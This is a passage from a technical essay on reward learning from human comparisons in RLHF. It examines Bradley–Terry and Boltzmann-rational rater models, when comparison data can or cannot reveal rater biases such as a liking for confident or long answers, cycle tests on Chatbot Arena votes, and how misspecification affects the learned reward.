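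Random-utility theory starts from values. In Sun and colleagues' version for RLHF, every answer has a fixed true utility. Each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's utility and picks the answer with the higher total. Each rater is therefore perfectly consistent, and the randomness comes from which rater is judging. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across raters, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the share of raters who pick a given answer.

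The standard logistic distribution is bell-shaped and centred on zero. The bell shape describes how raters differ, and a normal distribution would do almost as well. Centring it on zero is an assumption about value, because it means that biases cancel out and the majority picks the answer with the higher utility. If raters shared a liking for length, the centre would lie elsewhere for a pair of unequal length, and we could not detect this from their choices, because the shared bias would act as a default. The theory also treats all disagreement as bias around a common truth, but if 73 per cent of raters prefer A because tastes differ, there may be no such truth to recover.

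Part of the model's appeal is practical. Sun and colleagues trace the preference for the logistic curve over the normal one to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics, but neither is evidence about what raters value. They also argue that developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. They propose training an ordinary classifier instead, and compare the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental runs. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several finished answers but, as the last section showed, not for choosing between language models.

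Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a more general account. They treat many kinds of feedback as choices that are approximately rational for the reward the person intends. In a comparison, the person chooses between the two things they see. When someone switches a robot off, they choose between switching it off and doing nothing, so the robot can infer that they prefer it to stand still rather than carry on. They interpret physical corrections, spoken instructions and even the state in which people leave a room in the same way, and model all these choices as Boltzmann-rational.

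Jeon and colleagues justify Boltzmann rationality by supposing that people settle for options that are good enough, so their average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have the same shortfall. They select the one with the highest entropy, which adds the least further information, and prove that it is Boltzmann rationality with a β that depends on ε.

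This derivation doesn't supply the clauses that exclude the rival raters. Suppose two answers are worth 1 and 0. A shortfall of 0.27 means the person picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time, so β is 1. A shortfall of 0.5 gives a β of 0, and a shortfall of 0.73 gives a β of −1. Jeon and colleagues list an "anti-rational" person at the negative extreme, so a positive β is a further assumption.

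Using the same β for every pair is another assumption. If the shortfall is still 0.27 when the answers are worth 3 and 0, the person picks the better one 91 per cent of the time, which gives a β of about 0.77. Any probability for a pair of unequal answers fits some value of β, so a liking for long answers would just appear as a different β for each pair. The account assumes that people are aiming at the reward and describes how they choose if they are.

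Christiano and colleagues did make one allowance for human error. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater responds at random, on the grounds that people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A over B) = 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

which always lies between 5 and 95 per cent. This limits the damage from a slip. If a rater picks an answer that the reward model scores 10 points lower than the other, the ordinary loss is about 10, but with the allowance it is about 3. Random responses favour neither answer, however. The allowance covers a rater who presses the wrong key or stops paying attention, but not one who leans towards a confident tone. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, uses the Bradley–Terry formula without information about the raters' irrationality or systematic bias, and acknowledges that this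 could lead to poor inferences about their preferences.

### One loss function, several readings

The loss that developers minimise when they fit a reward model doesn't mention values, and one can derive it without them. Pukdee and colleagues start from the data, a collection of records that each contain a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. If some process draws the winner and the loser independently for each prompt, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, and the score of an answer is

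r = log (its share of the winners / its share of the losers)

An answer that makes up 30 per cent of the winners and 10 per cent of the losers scores log 3, or about 1.1. One that makes up 10 per cent of the winners and 20 per cent of the losers scores about −0.7. When the two are compared, the first wins six times out of seven.

Data of this kind don't require a rater. Pukdee and colleagues note that a developer could take the winners from a good generator and the losers from a bad one, and the score would then show which generator an answer more likely came from. In ordinary comparisons, the winners and losers need not be independent. But whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits a rater's choices perfectly, some process with independent winners and losers would produce the same probabilities, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the scores are anybody's values.

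Dumoulin and colleagues interpret the same loss as density estimation, or learning a probability distribution from data. They assume a rater has an implicit distribution over answers and chooses between two answers in proportion to their probabilities. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of this distribution, up to a constant. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons between numbers, a small neural network recovered a distribution with two peaks.

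These readings can lead to different language models. With rewards of (2, 1, 0), a developer who wants the highest average reward would have the model always write answers like A. A developer who reads the scores as log probabilities might want the model to match the distribution, writing A 67 per cent of the time, B 24 per cent and C 9 per cent.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model produces a compromise between staying close to that model and maximizing reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives a formula in which the ideal model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward / penalty weight). If the starting model writes all three answers equally often and the penalty weight is 1, the result is the 67–24–9 split. With a smaller weight, the model writes A more often. The comparisons don't show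 which mixture the rater would want.

### Methods without a reward function

The difficulty might come from giving each answer a score. DPO still does this, because it relies on the Bradley–Terry model. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) avoid scoring each answer separately. Their preference model takes two answers together and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They look for a language model that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two language models in which the preferred answer wins.

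The method can handle preferences that form a cycle. In an example based on one from Munos and colleagues, 32 per cent of people prefer B to A, 34 per cent prefer A to C, and 34 per cent prefer C to B. Each group splits evenly on the other pairs. Overall, most people prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B. A Bradley–Terry fit gives A a slightly higher reward than the others, so a language model trained only to maximise reward would always write A. If the group that prefers B to A were slightly larger than the others, the model would always write B. The Nash solution writes A and B 34 per cent of the time each and C 32 per cent, and small changes in the groups' sizes change these shares only slightly.

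So the method drops the common β and the requirement that preferences form a ranking. It still assumes that an answer is better if people choose it. In the original three-answer example, A beats both B and C, so the Nash solution is to write A every time, whether raters value A most or merely like its length. A group of contrary raters would distort this method's results as badly as the Bradley–Terry model's. The rater model no longer assumes that β is positive or that there are no defaults, but the objective still depends on both assumptions if it is meant to give people what they value.

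Munos and colleagues also show that maximising reward and winning comparisons can be different goals even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose a cautious language model always writes answers with a reward of 0, while a bold one writes answers with a reward of 3 60 per cent of the time and −10 otherwise. The cautious model has the higher average reward, 0 against −2.2, but the bold model wins 57 per cent of the comparisons between them. Collecting more comparisons would make both figures more precise but wouldn't help the developer decide which one to care about.

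### Is approval enough?

A defender of RLHF can reply that it does not require knowing anyone's values. The theorem is about inferring values, whereas RLHF only has to predict which answers raters will approve of and then produce such answers. Christiano and colleagues similarly describe their goal as behaviour that the human prefers, and they treat the reward as a hidden factor that explains the human's judgements. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an inference culture in economics, where the aim is to recover people's preferences from data, with a control culture in reinforcement learning, where the aim is to act well. The reply places RLHF in the control culture.

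If approval is the only target, the reply succeeds against the theorem. Compatible planner–reward pairs all predict the same behaviour by definition, so a developer who only wants predictions doesn't have to choose between them. The developer can test the predictions on new comparisons. If training leads to unfamiliar answers that the reward model misjudges, the developer can show those answers to raters and correct the model. Testing and correcting the model are ordinary statistical tasks that don't require an assumption about how rational the raters are.

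The drawback is that the learned reward means much less. A score of 2 now means only that raters of a certain kind, under certain conditions, would choose an answer over one with a score of 0 about 88 per cent of the time, not that they value it. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds over an average comparison. Approval after five seconds can differ from approval after an hour of study, so the developer has to decide which one to predict.

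The developer also has to decide what to do with the predictions. "Maximise approval" is ambiguous, because of the cautious and the bold language model, one has the higher average score and the other wins more comparisons. The developer also needs a reason to maximise approval at all. If a rater usually picks the worse answer, maximising that rater's approval using accurate predictions would produce a language model that mostly writes bad answers. A developer may reasonably believe that few raters are like this, but that belief is again a normative assumption. The developer still needs it to justify training on the data, though no longer to interpret them.

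How much this matters depends on the task. If raters laugh at a joke, the joke has mostly succeeded. But their approval of an answer about a drug dose is useful only if they tend to approve of the correct dose. A developer who calls the learned reward a measure of helpfulness assumes they do.

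## Can comparison data show that the rater model is wrong?

A wrong statistical model often fits its data visibly badly. If a statistician draws a straight line through points that lie on a curve, the points sit above the line in some places and below it in others. More data make the pattern clearer, and the statistician can then choose a better model. Comparison data can reveal some errors in the Bradley–Terry model in the same way, but usually not those caused by a rater's liking for long or confident answers. If developers could find every error this way, the impossibility result would matter little in practice.

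### The cycle test

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for a pair are the difference between two scores, so the scores cancel around a loop of comparisons:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The log odds must therefore sum to zero around every loop. In the three-answer example they were 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −2 for C over A, which sum to zero. If raters had instead picked A over C only 73 per cent of the time, the log odds for C over A would have been −1. The sum would then have been 1, and no set of scores could have reproduced the choices. Most raters would still have preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, so the data can fail this test even when the majority choices form a consistent ranking.

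Xing proves that passing the test is also enough. If a chain of comparisons links all the answers and every loop sums to zero, some Bradley–Terry reward fits exactly. One can build it by giving one answer a score of 0 and scoring each other answer by the sum of the log odds along a path from it to that one. Every path gives the same total, because two paths with different totals would form a loop whose sum isn't zero.

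Developers can rarely run this test on RLHF data, because it requires loops and a good estimate of the log odds for every pair in them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, has three to five raters for each comparison but only two answers per prompt. A single pair forms no loop, so the model can match any split of the votes. Xiao, Shi and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that InstructGPT's raters saw four to nine answers to each prompt. That many answers do form loops, but the raters ranked them, and a ranking can't contain a cycle, whatever separate comparisons would have shown. One label also reveals very little about a pair's log odds, and Xiao and colleagues add that usually only one person labels each comparison, since a second label would double the cost.

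An indirect test is possible, because a reward model generalises from one prompt to another. A developer can train a second model that takes both answers together, as Munos and colleagues do, and see whether it predicts new choices better. If it does, the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If it doesn't, the Bradley–Terry model may still be wrong. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, ran a statistical test on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and votes on chatbots, and rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all of them. Yet on six of the eight, simple ratings based on one score per player predicted results better than more flexible methods did. The flexible methods need more data, and most pairs of players meet too rarely to provide it.

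Makur and Singh (2024) show in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that, with n items and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest deviation from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Four times as many comparisons per pair therefore halve it. Even a small k is enough if there are many items, which is encouraging for anyone who can collect comparisons of every pair.

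### What the fit converges to when the test fails

A failed test doesn't stop anyone from training a reward model. The usual loss still has a minimum, and Pukdee and colleagues show where it lies. For each pair, let q be the true probability that a rater picks the first answer, and p the probability that the fitted model predicts. The loss is then a constant plus the average, over all pairs, of

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

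This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals q and grows as the prediction gets worse. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. The fit is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the raters' choices, but which model is closest depends on which pairs the developer asked about.

Xing shows that when all the choices are near 50–50, the fit is approximately a least-squares projection, meaning that it minimises the weighted sum of the squared gaps between the log odds and the differences in score. The fit discards the remainder, a cyclic part that no scores can represent.

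Discarding it can put the wrong answer first even if the majority of raters picks the better answer in every comparison. In Xing's example, A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The raters have no defaults, but they pay much more attention to B's advantage over C than to A's advantage over either. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. All three are positive, so the majority is right each time. But the log odds around the loop sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε rather than 0, so the data fail the test.

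Set C's score to 0, and call A's score x and B's score y. If the three pairs appear equally often, the fit minimises

(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε. The solution is x = 8/3 ε and y = 10/3 ε, so the learned reward ranks B above A. B's clear win over C raises its learned reward more than its narrow defeat by A lowers it.

Xing finds the same order at ε = 0.4, where the choices are no longer close to even. Raters pick A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent, and B over C 88 per cent. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the sum of each answer's win rates against all the others. This helps explain the reversal, because A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average and B wins 64 per cent.

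The ranking also depends on how often each pair appears. If the data included A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would rank A first with the same small log odds, even though no rater had changed their mind.

Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing the votes on each pair with one label, the majority's choice. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many pairs they win. In Xing's example, A wins two pairs, B wins one and C wins none, so this restores the correct order.

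But a failed test doesn't show what is wrong with the raters, so it doesn't show which repair to use. Suppose that B is the best answer, and that the true rewards for A, B and C are 8/3 ε, 10/3 ε and 0. Defaults of 5/3 ε towards A over B, B over C and C over A would produce the same log odds. The ordinary fit would then be correct, and taking the majority's choice would introduce an error. Detecting the misfit also takes many labels. With ε = 0.1, the loop sum is 0.5, and a developer needs about 200 labels for each pair before this is two standard errors from zero.

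### The votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on the responses of two language models, provides the repeated comparisons that RLHF datasets lack. Xing started with 57,477 of its contests between 64 models, dropped ties, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest group of models still linked by these pairs contained 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Linking 32 models takes 31 pairs, and each of the other 43 closes a loop, so the data allow 43 independent checks.

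Xing split the log odds into the part that scores can represent and the cyclic part, which made up 4.2 per cent of the total, measured by weighted squares. Chance alone produces some cyclic part, because a finite number of votes gives only rough log odds. To find out how much, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 per cent in the simulations and was rarely as large as the observed share (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result. So a single score per model does not fully explain these votes, unless chance played an unusually large part.

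The misfit is small, however. In the three-answer reversal above, the cyclic share is 31 per cent. On the Arena votes, the best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and Xing estimates that only about 0.0013 remain after allowing for noise. No single loop of three models stands out, and the evidence comes from a slight excess across all the loops.

Tang and colleagues also reject the Bradley–Terry model on Arena data, using 129 models and about 1.5 million votes (p = 0.001). They, too, find that the deviation hardly affects prediction. The Elo chess rating system, which adjusts Bradley–Terry scores after every contest, had an average loss of 0.6607, compared with 0.6611 and 0.6619 for the two more flexible methods and 0.6931 for guessing 50–50.

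Xing's result is weaker when ties are included. They made up 31 per cent of the contests, and counting each as half a win for both sides raises the p-value to 0.06. If the analysis also includes pairs with few votes, the excess is no longer significant. Xing attributes this to a large number of uninformative labels, which seems plausible, but some visitors may vote for a tie because they judge the responses equally good.

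A bigger problem is that pooling votes from many people and prompts can create a cyclic part even if every visitor follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose that on coding prompts the log odds are 2 for model A over model B, 0 for B over C and 2 for A over C, while on essay prompts they are 0, 2 and 2. Each set passes the cycle test. If half the prompts are of each kind, visitors pick A over B 69 per cent of the time, B over C 69 per cent and A over C 88 per cent. The pooled log odds are about 0.8, 0.8 and 2, so the loop sum is −0.4. The Arena result is therefore good evidence that one number per chatbot is not enough to describe the pooled votes, but much weaker evidence that raters are inattentive or that the answers to a single prompt have no consistent reward.

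### Misfit without mistakes

People can also fail the cycle test without making mistakes. In the example from Munos and colleagues, groups with different tastes produced a cycle. A cycle can also arise when everyone has a complete and consistent ranking, as in the Condorcet paradox, which Xiao and colleagues describe. If three equal groups rank the answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The log odds sum to about 2.1 around the loop, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

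*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) hypothesizes that loops in judgements of text come from trade-offs between several qualities. It compares preferences to the board game Stratego, in which a higher-ranked piece usually wins but a few pieces beat one another in a circle. Safety and truthfulness might produce a general ranking of answers, while brevity or style produces local exceptions. On this view, a loop reflects part of what people value, and a developer who treats it as error would discard that information.

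Luce's axiom, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, also fails without anyone choosing irrationally. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that choices between texts violate it because many texts mean the same thing. Suppose a program guesses a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. People then split evenly between the answers "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added, the axiom requires "dog" and "cat" to stay equally popular, so if all three words have equal scores, each would get a third of the choices. But dog lovers have no reason to switch, so a more sensible prediction is that half of people still choose "dog" and a quarter choose each of the other words.

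A dataset of pairs would not reveal this violation. Half of all people pick "dog" over "cat", half pick "dog" over "feline", and the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". The log odds are zero for every pair, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. The violation appears only when people choose from longer lists.

Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. Simulated raters picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time, whether they saw one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A reward model trained on the pairs predicted about 70 per cent of new choices correctly, but one trained on the lists of four did worse than guessing. In those lists, three similar GPT-4 answers split the 70 per cent, so each was picked about 23 per cent of the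 time, compared with 30 per cent for the short answer. The reward model therefore tended to score short answers higher.

GPT-4 also stood in for the raters, so the experiment shows how such choices affect a reward model but not how often people make them. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw isn't pronounced when raters see only pairs. They suggest that developers might convert a choice from a list into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have other flaws. One appears in their own example if the chosen answer counts as beating each of the other three. The short answer then gets three wins each time somebody picks it but only one loss each time somebody doesn't, so it would win 56 per cent of its comparisons and the reward model would still score it higher.

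Testing the axiom on lists is also much harder than testing the Bradley–Terry model on pairs. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that the number of samples required by any general test with a low worst-case error grows exponentially with the number of alternatives.

### Mistakes without misfit

Now suppose a developer wants accurate answers. Answer A is short and accurate, B is longer and has a small error, and C is long, confident and mostly wrong. Their deliberative rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The raters can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, with β equal to 1 for every pair, but they also like a confident tone. This default adds 0 to A, 2 to B and 4 to C.

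| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Default | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Fitted reward | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The log odds are 1 for B over A, 1 for C over B and 2 for C over A, so they sum to zero around the loop (1 + 1 − 2 = 0). As with the earlier preference for length, the fit is perfect but reverses the true order.

The choices show no sign of a problem. The cyclic share is zero, so the Arena test would find only noise, and a more flexible model would predict new choices no better. Changing how often each pair appears doesn't change the fit, so the reward also looks robust. Taking the majority's choice doesn't help, because C wins the majority in both of its comparisons. In Xing's example of uneven attention, the misfit was large, but the majorities were all correct and only the top two answers changed places. The size of the misfit is therefore a poor measure of the size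 of the error.

A preference for familiar formats or concise answers is another of Xing's examples of a default that adds a fixed number of points to each answer. Such defaults are probably common, since an answer's length, format and tone don't depend on the answer it is compared with.

A real default may not give each answer a fixed number of points. For example, raters might notice length only when the answers differ by more than 100 words. If three equally good answers have 300, 220 and 140 words, length then affects only the comparison between the first and the last, and the loop sum isn't zero. But any set of defaults splits into a part that gives each answer a fixed number of points and a cyclic part. With a constant β, the reward adds nothing to any loop sum, so the cycle test measures only the cyclic part. The fit adds the fixed points to the learned reward.

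### Which assumptions the choices can refute

The clauses of the Bradley–Terry model each have some violations that comparisons can reveal and others that they can't.

| Clause | Violations that comparisons can reveal | Violations that they cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| β is positive | Raters pick the worse answer for some pairs but not others | Raters tend to pick the worse answer for every pair |
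| There are no defaults | The pull depends on the particular pair or on the order of the answers | Each answer has its own fixed pull, such as the effect of its length |
| β is the same for every pair | Most patterns of uneven attention | Patterns that happen to look like a difference in scores, such as multipliers of 1/9, 1 and 1/5 for rewards of 10, 1 and 0 |

A developer with enough repeated comparisons can detect the left-hand violations because they usually make it impossible to reproduce the choices with one number per answer. These violations are ordinary misspecification, and the developer can respond by trying a richer model. But a misfit doesn't prove that a particular clause is false. Raters who follow Thurstone's normal curve would fail the cycle test slightly, with a loop sum of about −0.1 in the three-answer example, even though their rewards are in the right order.

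Whether a developer can measure a rater's bias depends partly on what the developer can vary. Makur and Singh note that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent home advantage in sport, and it can't represent a rater's preference for whichever answer comes first for the same reason. If the log odds of choosing A over B are 1.5 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, raters' default preference for the first answer adds 0.5 to its log odds. The developer can measure this by swapping the order of the answers, which leaves both texts unchanged. Length is harder to test this way, because swapping the answers' lengths means rewriting them, which may also change their rewards.

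Collecting more comparisons of the same answers doesn't reveal the violations in the right-hand column. The Arena data contains 43 loops that can be used to check whether one score per model is enough. Even if the scores had passed every check, the 31 differences between them could still have reflected quality, a shared liking for confident prose, or any sum of the two.

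## How wrong is the learned reward when the rater model is wrong?

Comparisons don't reveal every rater bias, but a slightly wrong rater model may still be useful, as many statistical models are. If a small error in the rater model causes only a small error in the learned reward, developers can improve the rater model gradually and expect the learned reward to improve with it. The impossibility result would then describe a worst case that careful developers rarely meet.

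### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) support this view mathematically in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They study how to infer rewards from actions rather than comparisons. An observer watches someone perform a task, assumes a planner (a model of how the person chooses actions given a reward function), and picks the reward function that makes the person's actions most likely. The reward function depends on a list of numbers θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one, and the error in the planner as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and those the assumed planner predicts for the same reward.

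One of their theorems covers continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. It shows that for any dataset and any assumed planner, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the planner predicts, in every situation and for every reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. Every action in the dataset is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error does not come from unlucky data.

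In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with θ near 1 values high numbers, and someone with θ near 0 values low ones. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But θ is really near 0, and people with such a low θ overweight a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that were observed. The example also doesn't carry over to a rater who has only two options, since there is no tiny interval to overweight.

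Their other main theorem is the hopeful one:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ\* is the true one, and D is the planner's average error in the situations the person meets, calculated at the true reward. Halving D halves the bound.

The theorem assumes that, given the true planner, only one θ fits the data best. It also assumes that, for both the true and the assumed planner, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, this second assumption means that an action which has become less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again as θ rises further. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla and would never switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Their counterexample is a small maze in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4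 or above 6, but not in between.

The guarantee can be very loose. For a person with mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to their actions, Hong and colleagues bound D by the size of the mistake times a constant, which is about 100,000 in their gridworlds (simple mazes made of squares). Their experiments are more encouraging, because the error in the reward grew steadily with the error in the planner, without sudden jumps, both in the mazes and in a spacecraft-landing game.

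Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The unknown reward was the position of the landing pad, so an observer who took these players for experts would tend to put the pad in the wrong place. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed planner from near-perfect play towards the imitation.

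### Do raters meet the assumptions?

Uniqueness is the easier assumption for raters to meet. Once the planner is fixed, a chain of comparisons determines every difference in reward.

The curvature assumption is harder to satisfy. In the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature for a pair is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of either choice. It is 0.25 for equally good answers, 0.20 for a reward difference of 1 and 0.05 for a difference of 3, and it approaches zero as the difference grows. Since the bound divides by c, it becomes useless if some answers are far better than others. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a similar bound for comparisons by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the curvature above 0.18. This is a strong restriction, because it means raters never choose the better of two answers more than 73 per cent of the time.

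*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows how an error of about one percentage point in one predicted preference can greatly change another. Suppose raters pick A over C about 99 per cent of the time and C over B 2 per cent of the time. If a model estimates the first figure at 98.01 per cent, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts an even split between A and B. If it estimates 99.99 per cent, the formula predicts that raters will pick A over B 99.5 per cent of the time.

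Occasional slips also break the curvature assumption. Christiano and colleagues allowed for raters who respond at random 10 per cent of the time. In that model, the log probability of a choice curves the wrong way once the chosen answer is more than about 1.5 points worse than the other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover such slips, though they may still do little harm.

Raters who share a liking for a confident tone, however, can satisfy both assumptions. This preference adds a fixed amount to the log odds, which moves the curve sideways without changing its shape. Even a rater who consistently picks the worse answer satisfies the curvature assumption. So the theorem covers many biased raters, but their bias counts as planner error, and the bound grows with it.

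If the error in the reward is small, the language model trained on it should also be close to the best one. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that the model falls short of the best one by at most the largest error in the difference in reward between any two responses, provided that the model is flexible enough to follow the learned reward. Together, these results give the strongest form of the misspecification view, in which a nearly correct rater model leads to a nearly correct reward and so to a nearly ideal language model.

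Other work on actions gives less reason for optimism about the first link. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that Boltzmann rationality tolerates many more kinds of error than an assumption of perfect rationality, which tolerates none. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that assuming Boltzmann rationality keeps the error in the learned reward small only if the real person acts like a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that none of the three standard planners is robust to arbitrary small changes in behaviour. These results don't contradict Hong and colleagues, whose curvature assumption excludes awkward cases.

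For raters, the 2024 condition means that any extra points they give an answer for its tone become part of the learned reward, so the error is small if those points are few.

### Assuming the wrong kind of person

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured what happens when the assumed planner is very different from the real one. They also studied actions, all taken by simulated people. They modelled eight departures from perfect rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. The simulated people acted in small random worlds with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions, and an observer tried to infer each person's reward function.

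When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, the inference could be worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. An observer who assumes this person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. More data of this kind would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

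However, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better in many cases than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even an observer who assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness did better.

Biased people could also be more informative than rational ones, if the observer correctly modelled how they planned. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned 7 steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their reward, so the observer gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. Drivers who planned only 3 steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed, and the observer gained 0.70 units. So irrationality by itself need not prevent an observer from learning what someone values, and the harm comes from misjudging the kind of irrationality.

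In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied errors in β when learning from comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops. They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater picks an answer that is 1 point worse than the other. With β = 1, the true rewards give this choice a probability of 27 per cent, so it is only weak evidence against them. With β = 5, the probability is 0.7 per cent, so the observer treats a simple slip as strong evidence that the true rewards are wrong. With β = 0.2, it is 45 per cent, so the observer learns little from the choice but isn't badly misled.

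*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same asymmetry for demonstrations. For comparisons, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that overstating β had little effect, but the overstated values influenced only the choice of questions and raters.

The asymmetry may matter less in standard RLHF, where using the same wrong β for every pair only changes the scale of the learned reward. Ghosal and colleagues instead choose among 1,000 candidate reward functions, which limits how far the scale can adjust. Rescaling the reward can't compensate for a β that varies between pairs, so *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for labels that seem likely to be unreliable.

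Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether a well-chosen β can compensate for biases that the model leaves out. In simulated demonstrations, it helped with short-sightedness but not with optimism. However, for one extremely short-sighted person, Boltzmann rationality reproduced the behaviour closely with almost any reward function about equally well, so the observer couldn't recover the true one. In a study with seven people, adjusting β improved inference from demonstrations, which the interface made difficult to give. It made little difference for comparisons, because the participants answered those almost perfectly.

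The observer can also be wrong about the options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs would conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors with demonstrations in four gridworlds containing lava. The median loss of reward was zero for every class of error, but the worst class had an average loss of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. Two neighbouring classes averaged 0.23 and about zero. In the worst class, the person can't choose the best option, and the robot also leaves out some of the options they do have. If someone picks the less bad of two terrible routes, but the robot wrongly assumes several better ones were available,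 it may infer that they prefer to walk through lava.

Comparisons largely avoid this problem, because the developer knows which two answers the rater chose between. This is an advantage of RLHF over learning from actions. The rater also doesn't have to plan ahead to compare answers, so short-sighted planning, one of the main biases in these studies, matters less.

### Swapped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much wrong labels damage reward models for text. He took about 160,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of them. He then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

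Wu measured the reward margin, the average difference in score between the chosen and the rejected answer in fresh comparisons. The smaller model's margin halved when he swapped 16.3 per cent of the labels, and the larger model's halved at 32.6 per cent. Accuracy, the share of fresh comparisons in which the chosen answer scored higher, changed much less. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 per cent and 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

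Wu takes this as a warning that accuracy can hide corruption. But much of the pattern is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If raters pick an answer with probability q and someone then swaps a random share s of the labels, the probability becomes

q(1 − 2s) + s

Randomly swapping fewer than half of the labels moves every pair closer to an even split but does not reverse the majority. For a pair with log odds of 2, swapping 20 per cent of the labels halves the log odds. A reward model can still rank all the answers correctly with half the margin.

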